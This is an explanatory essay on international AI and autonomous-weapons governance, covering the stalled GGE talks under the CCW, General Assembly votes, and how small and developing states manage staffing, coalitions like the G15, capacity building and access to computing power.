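Höne thought an international AI agency would be "toothless" without binding law behind it. The GGE's history mostly supports her. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and the 2024 Pact for the Future called on the GGE to finish its work as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025. States missed both dates. Meanwhile, the use of drones in war has grown quickly. NPR, citing the UN, reports that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. Most of these drones still have a human operator,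 so the figure does not measure harm from LAWS, but it indicates how widely armed forces already use machines that could be made autonomous.

The GGE exposes a gap in Höne's argument. It operates under a binding treaty, the CCW, which has a small support unit, so the arrangement resembles the convention with a secretariat that she proposed for AI. The GGE is still weak because the treaty contains no specific rules on LAWS and its parties can add them only by consensus. A binding AI convention could have the same problem if its parties had to agree unanimously on every new obligation. The procedure for adding rules to a treaty may matter as much as whether the treaty is binding.

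Binding rules on war already exist, and states do not always follow them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that commanders remain accountable for the lawful use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable. A treaty on LAWS would clarify what commanders must do to meet that responsibility, but governments would still have to enforce it.

A majority in the UN General Assembly can outvote objectors, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons do not bind states. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and resolution 79/62 a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. Resolution 79/62 led to consultations in New York in 2025, which were open to states outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163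 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later, states at the review conference in Geneva could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

The votes show how much support decision-making by consensus can hide, but they overstate support for a treaty. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but opposed a mandate for binding negotiations in 2026. A government can vote for a resolution to express concern without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

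States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, either through the General Assembly or in a separate process. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and produced strong bans that the United States, Russia, China and India have not joined. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks because it thought splitting them between forums would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also wanted a single process. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could restore the provisions that Austria and Panama found missing from the GGE's text, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. Russia has called discussing LAWS outside the CCW counterproductive.

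## Small and developing states in AI negotiations

The CCW works by consensus, so its smallest party has the same right to object as Russia or the United States. To use that right well, a government needs a diplomat who has read the draft, understood it and obtained instructions from home. Many small and developing states cannot count on having one, and their position is a recurring concern in Höne's work.

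### Why most states need to cooperate

Höne argues that states with plenty of data, money and skilled people benefit most from AI, so it may widen the existing gap between countries. Almost no country except the United States and China has enough of all three to exploit AI alone, so the others have to cooperate, and they need a forum that is open to all of them. In 2023 Höne wrote of "a real danger" that countries less able to develop and deploy AI would fall further behind. A UN panel gave a similar warning in July 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

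Recent figures support Höne's premise about resources. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, 83% of it in the United States, according to *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University report by Cai and Guan (2026). China came second with $12.4 billion, but this excludes state-backed funding, which UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) puts at $210 billion over a decade. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total. About 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries.

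Höne's claim that hardly anyone can manage alone is more convincing for building advanced models than for using AI. In November 2026 the UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on the subject, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The Panel found several routes to AI capacity, and documented benefits from applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture. A farm ministry, for example, does not need its own frontier model to detect crop disease. But the Panel also found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A small country acting alone has little chance of persuading a foreign developer to fix these problems.

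Bargaining power is another reason for small states to cooperate. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, observes that technology companies have an incentive to work with governments in large markets but less reason to work with those in small ones. Products also spread before governments can react. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and countries that had no say in how its developer built it still had to deal with the consequences.

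### Capacity development

Capacity development is the training, funding and institution-building that let a state use AI and negotiate about it. DiploFoundation's 2019 report describes a UN roadmap for this work that covers infrastructure, data, individual skills and legal frameworks. The roadmap gives priority to developing countries, especially the poorest.

The four areas depend on each other. A health ministry that wants to use AI to read X-rays needs reliable electricity and computing power, images from its own hospitals, staff who can tell when the software is wrong, and a law on who may see patients' records. If one of these is missing, money spent on the other three may achieve little. But the areas mainly concern using and regulating AI at home, and a country could make progress in all of them without becoming better at negotiating.

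Höne has worked on digital foreign policy, in which a government treats digital technology as a tool, a topic and a changing environment for diplomacy, and coordinates its ministries accordingly. In *The Era of Digital Foreign Policy*, Kurbalija and Höne compared the strategies of Australia, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, then the only countries to have published comprehensive ones. They distinguished between building capacity inside one's own government and helping other countries to acquire it. Australia does both, training its own diplomats and supporting countries in South-East Asia and the Pacific.

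All five countries are rich, and many others could not set up an arrangement like Australia's, in which an ambassador coordinates five ministries and several agencies. Kurbalija and Höne did not think that every country needed such a strategy. They suggested that small and developing countries involve businesses, academics and civil society groups in making and carrying out digital foreign policy, and thought this "could be the only way" for these countries to stay represented in such a complex field. A university lecturer, for example, may be able to assess a technical proposal that nobody in the foreign ministry understands. One risk is that a company advising a small delegation may have its own interests in the outcome.

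In 2023 Höne added that international organisations should play a big role in narrowing the digital divide, and that the proposed international AI agency might take on some of this work, though she did not say how. Training programmes do not require a binding treaty, so an agency could start them even if states never agreed on the convention she wanted.

She also recommended two abilities to students and practitioners of international relations. One is "critical literacy", a basic understanding of digital technology that lets people question it critically, weigh its opportunities and risks, recognise who gains power from it and who might be harmed, and find sensible uses for it in their own work. A diplomat with critical literacy would know to ask whose faces developers had used to train a facial recognition system, even if they could not build one.

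"Boundary spanning", a concept from science diplomacy, means working across professions, such as science and policy. For Höne, boundary spanners build networks and keep collaborations going as well as passing on information. If a diplomat works with an engineer for several years instead of calling once for advice before a meeting, the engineer learns what a delegation can use and the diplomat learns which questions to ask. Höne also encouraged natural generalists to remain generalists, and doubted that skill in writing chatbot prompts would secure anyone's career. Her advice suits small foreign services, where one person often has to cover many subjects.

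### Who has a seat

UNCTAD used data from a UN advisory body to examine membership of seven major AI governance initiatives. These were the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the Global Partnership on AI's declaration, the G7's statement on its Hiroshima process, the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. G7 members largely drove these initiatives, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them.

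The number is high partly because of which initiatives were counted. Several came from organisations with restricted membership, so many of the 118 countries could not join. The list also leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact, which have nearly universal support. The figures are therefore good evidence for Höne's view that AI diplomacy needs a forum open to all, but weaker evidence of how many countries would use one.

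Access has improved since then. In February 2026 India hosted the first of the international AI summits to take place in the Global South, and 92 countries had signed its declaration by March, as Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish report in a brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI is open to every member state, but its first two meetings are in Geneva and New York, where travel costs and visas can keep people away. Narayanan and Danish want a developing country to host the third.

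Any party to the CCW can join the GGE's weapons talks, but by 2024, 63 states of the Global South had not joined the treaty, compared with one Western state, Andorra.

### Who has the staff

The figures on membership come from *Strained missions* (Bhila 2024), a study of how small states from the Global South cope with the GGE. Between May and December 2023, Bhila interviewed ten diplomats in Geneva: four from African states, three from Asian states, two from Latin America and one from the Middle East. Each was the only person at their mission who worked on disarmament. He also observed the GGE's meetings from 2022 onwards and reviewed recordings going back to 2017. He judged a state's size by its power and vulnerability, so his sample included countries of up to 45 million people.

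All ten diplomats raised the problem of small delegations. One recalled that a delegate from a weapons-producing country, assuming a team had divided up the GGE's report, asked which paragraph they were responsible for. The diplomat had to read the whole report alone. Others had to prepare statements, study proposals and respond to them while covering several other disarmament subjects, sometimes with two meetings at the same time.

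Diplomats often lacked support from home too. According to Bhila, most of these governments had no policy on emerging technologies, so diplomats had to teach themselves the subject and then convince officials at home that it mattered. Acting without approval could harm a diplomat's career. When an African diplomat in New York raised gender inequality in disarmament, the diplomat's government called with a strong warning about introducing unfamiliar ideas. One diplomat's critical literacy is of limited use if nobody at home shares it, which makes the coordination between ministries that Kurbalija and Höne recommended more important. Their suggestion of drawing on local academics may be harder to follow, because many small states have lost their experts to emigration.

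Some constraints had little to do with knowledge, and training would not remove them. Certain governments gave up points in the weapons talks in return for support on trade and development. One delegate told Bhila that they had thoughts on the topic but were waiting to hear from their partners, meaning China and Russia.

Other governments stayed away because they had more urgent concerns, such as debt, insurgencies or what three interviewees called "bread and butter" issues. One diplomat gave the example of Barbados, which is influential on climate change but absent from many other negotiations. Staying away may be the right decision for a country with a handful of diplomats, so low attendance does not always mean that others have excluded it.

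Ten interviews are too few to show how common each of these problems is. The sample probably understates them, because every interviewee came from a state with a mission in Geneva and someone there to follow disarmament, and some small states have neither.

### Who influences the text

A few small delegations have had more influence than their size would suggest. The State of Palestine sent one woman to the GGE, and an interviewee told Bhila that the Americans took her arguments seriously enough to hold informal meetings with her.

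The best example of small states working together is a coalition that Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines started in 2020. It had ten members when it submitted its first joint working paper in 2021 and 15 by January 2024, by which time it called itself the G15. Its members came from different regions, but they wanted a binding instrument and had diplomats who knew the subject well. The G15 argued that human control over force has value in itself, beyond helping armies comply with existing law. It also submitted a draft protocol, which gave other states treaty language to react to.

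Bhila concludes that the G15 forced the major powers to write their own proposals as draft articles and brought more ethics into the GGE's reports. One diplomat interpreted the draft articles as "the American way of extending their hand". However, the United States changed the form of its proposals more than its position, since it still opposed a mandate for binding negotiations in November 2026. The G15 shaped the discussion, but the GGE's final text that September needed every state's agreement and left out the ethical considerations that Panama, a founding member of the coalition, had wanted.

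Bhila points out that voting in the General Assembly requires little of small states, but they often vote on texts they did nothing to shape. Consensus-based talks give expertise more weight, as the Palestinian delegate showed, but they also require far more time, and small states' delegates have very little.

### Differences among developing countries

Cai and Guan argue that developing countries are too varied to form a single bloc on AI. India has a huge domestic market and the United Arab Emirates has capital and energy, while Fiji depends heavily on regional and international organisations for rules and expertise. Some countries rely mostly on American cloud services and others on Chinese infrastructure. The stronger countries want influence over technical standards, while the weaker ones want funding and basic infrastructure. Cai and Guan covered only about 22 countries and regions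 and estimated some of the capabilities they compared, but the differences are too large to depend on exact measurements.

In the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group issued statements in 2017 and 2018, but an interviewee told Bhila that whichever state held the chair mostly reused earlier wording. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement also disagreed about disarmament. The G15 could go further because only states that already shared its aims joined it.

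Höne's case does not require developing countries to act as one, because a forum open to all can contain many coalitions. Cai and Guan expect groups to form around particular issues, such as affordable computing or data in local languages. Large groups can still be useful for making general demands. In January 2026, during preparations for the Global Dialogue, the G77 and China called attention to developing countries' lack of infrastructure, connectivity and skills, according to the South Centre brief. Such a group is more likely to have difficulty when it has to decide which members should get money first.

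### Dependence on foreign technology

Training alone leaves a government dependent on foreign chips, cloud platforms, models and software to run its services. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many countries face between proprietary American systems and downloadable Chinese models. Cai and Guan point out that free models still require chips and engineers, and that most developers do not disclose the training data, which makes independent checks difficult. They also warn that short training courses can leave recipients reliant on the vendor after a project ends, and recommend teaching governments to maintain systems and negotiate contracts.

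This is a serious objection to relying on critical literacy, but such training can still help. An official who understands the technology is more likely to notice a contract that makes it expensive to change supplier. The UN roadmap also included infrastructure from the start, although that infrastructure still needs funding.

Several recent proposals address that gap. Cai and Guan want every region to have at least one shared computing centre with 10,000 or more high-end graphics processors, the chips developers use to train and run AI models. The least developed countries would get time on them at reduced rates. UNCTAD had earlier suggested a similar facility, spread over several sites but modelled on CERN, where many countries pay for equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. Chatham House favours "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool their resources without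 waiting for a worldwide agreement. It cites a Brazilian plan that supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners.

A shared centre would give researchers the computing power to adapt a model to their own language and test it, which no course can provide. It would reduce costs for the participating countries and might help them get better terms from suppliers. They would still depend on foreign suppliers, since Nvidia alone had about 90% of the market for graphics processors in late 2024, according to UNCTAD, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. The governments would also have to agree on where to put the centre and how to divide its computing time, which could be difficult to negotiate.

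Lack of money is the other obstacle. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. This equals about 1% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. The money would also buy less in some of the places that need it most. The South Centre brief cites an estimate that data centres in Africa can cost 10–20% more to build than centres of the same capacity elsewhere, and notes that tropical climates raise maintenance costs.

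Narayanan and Danish also want future international events on AI to set aside money and technical support so that developing countries can take part. This would cost far less than a data centre and would more directly help the diplomats Bhila interviewed, since the computing power would not add a second diplomat to a mission that has only one.
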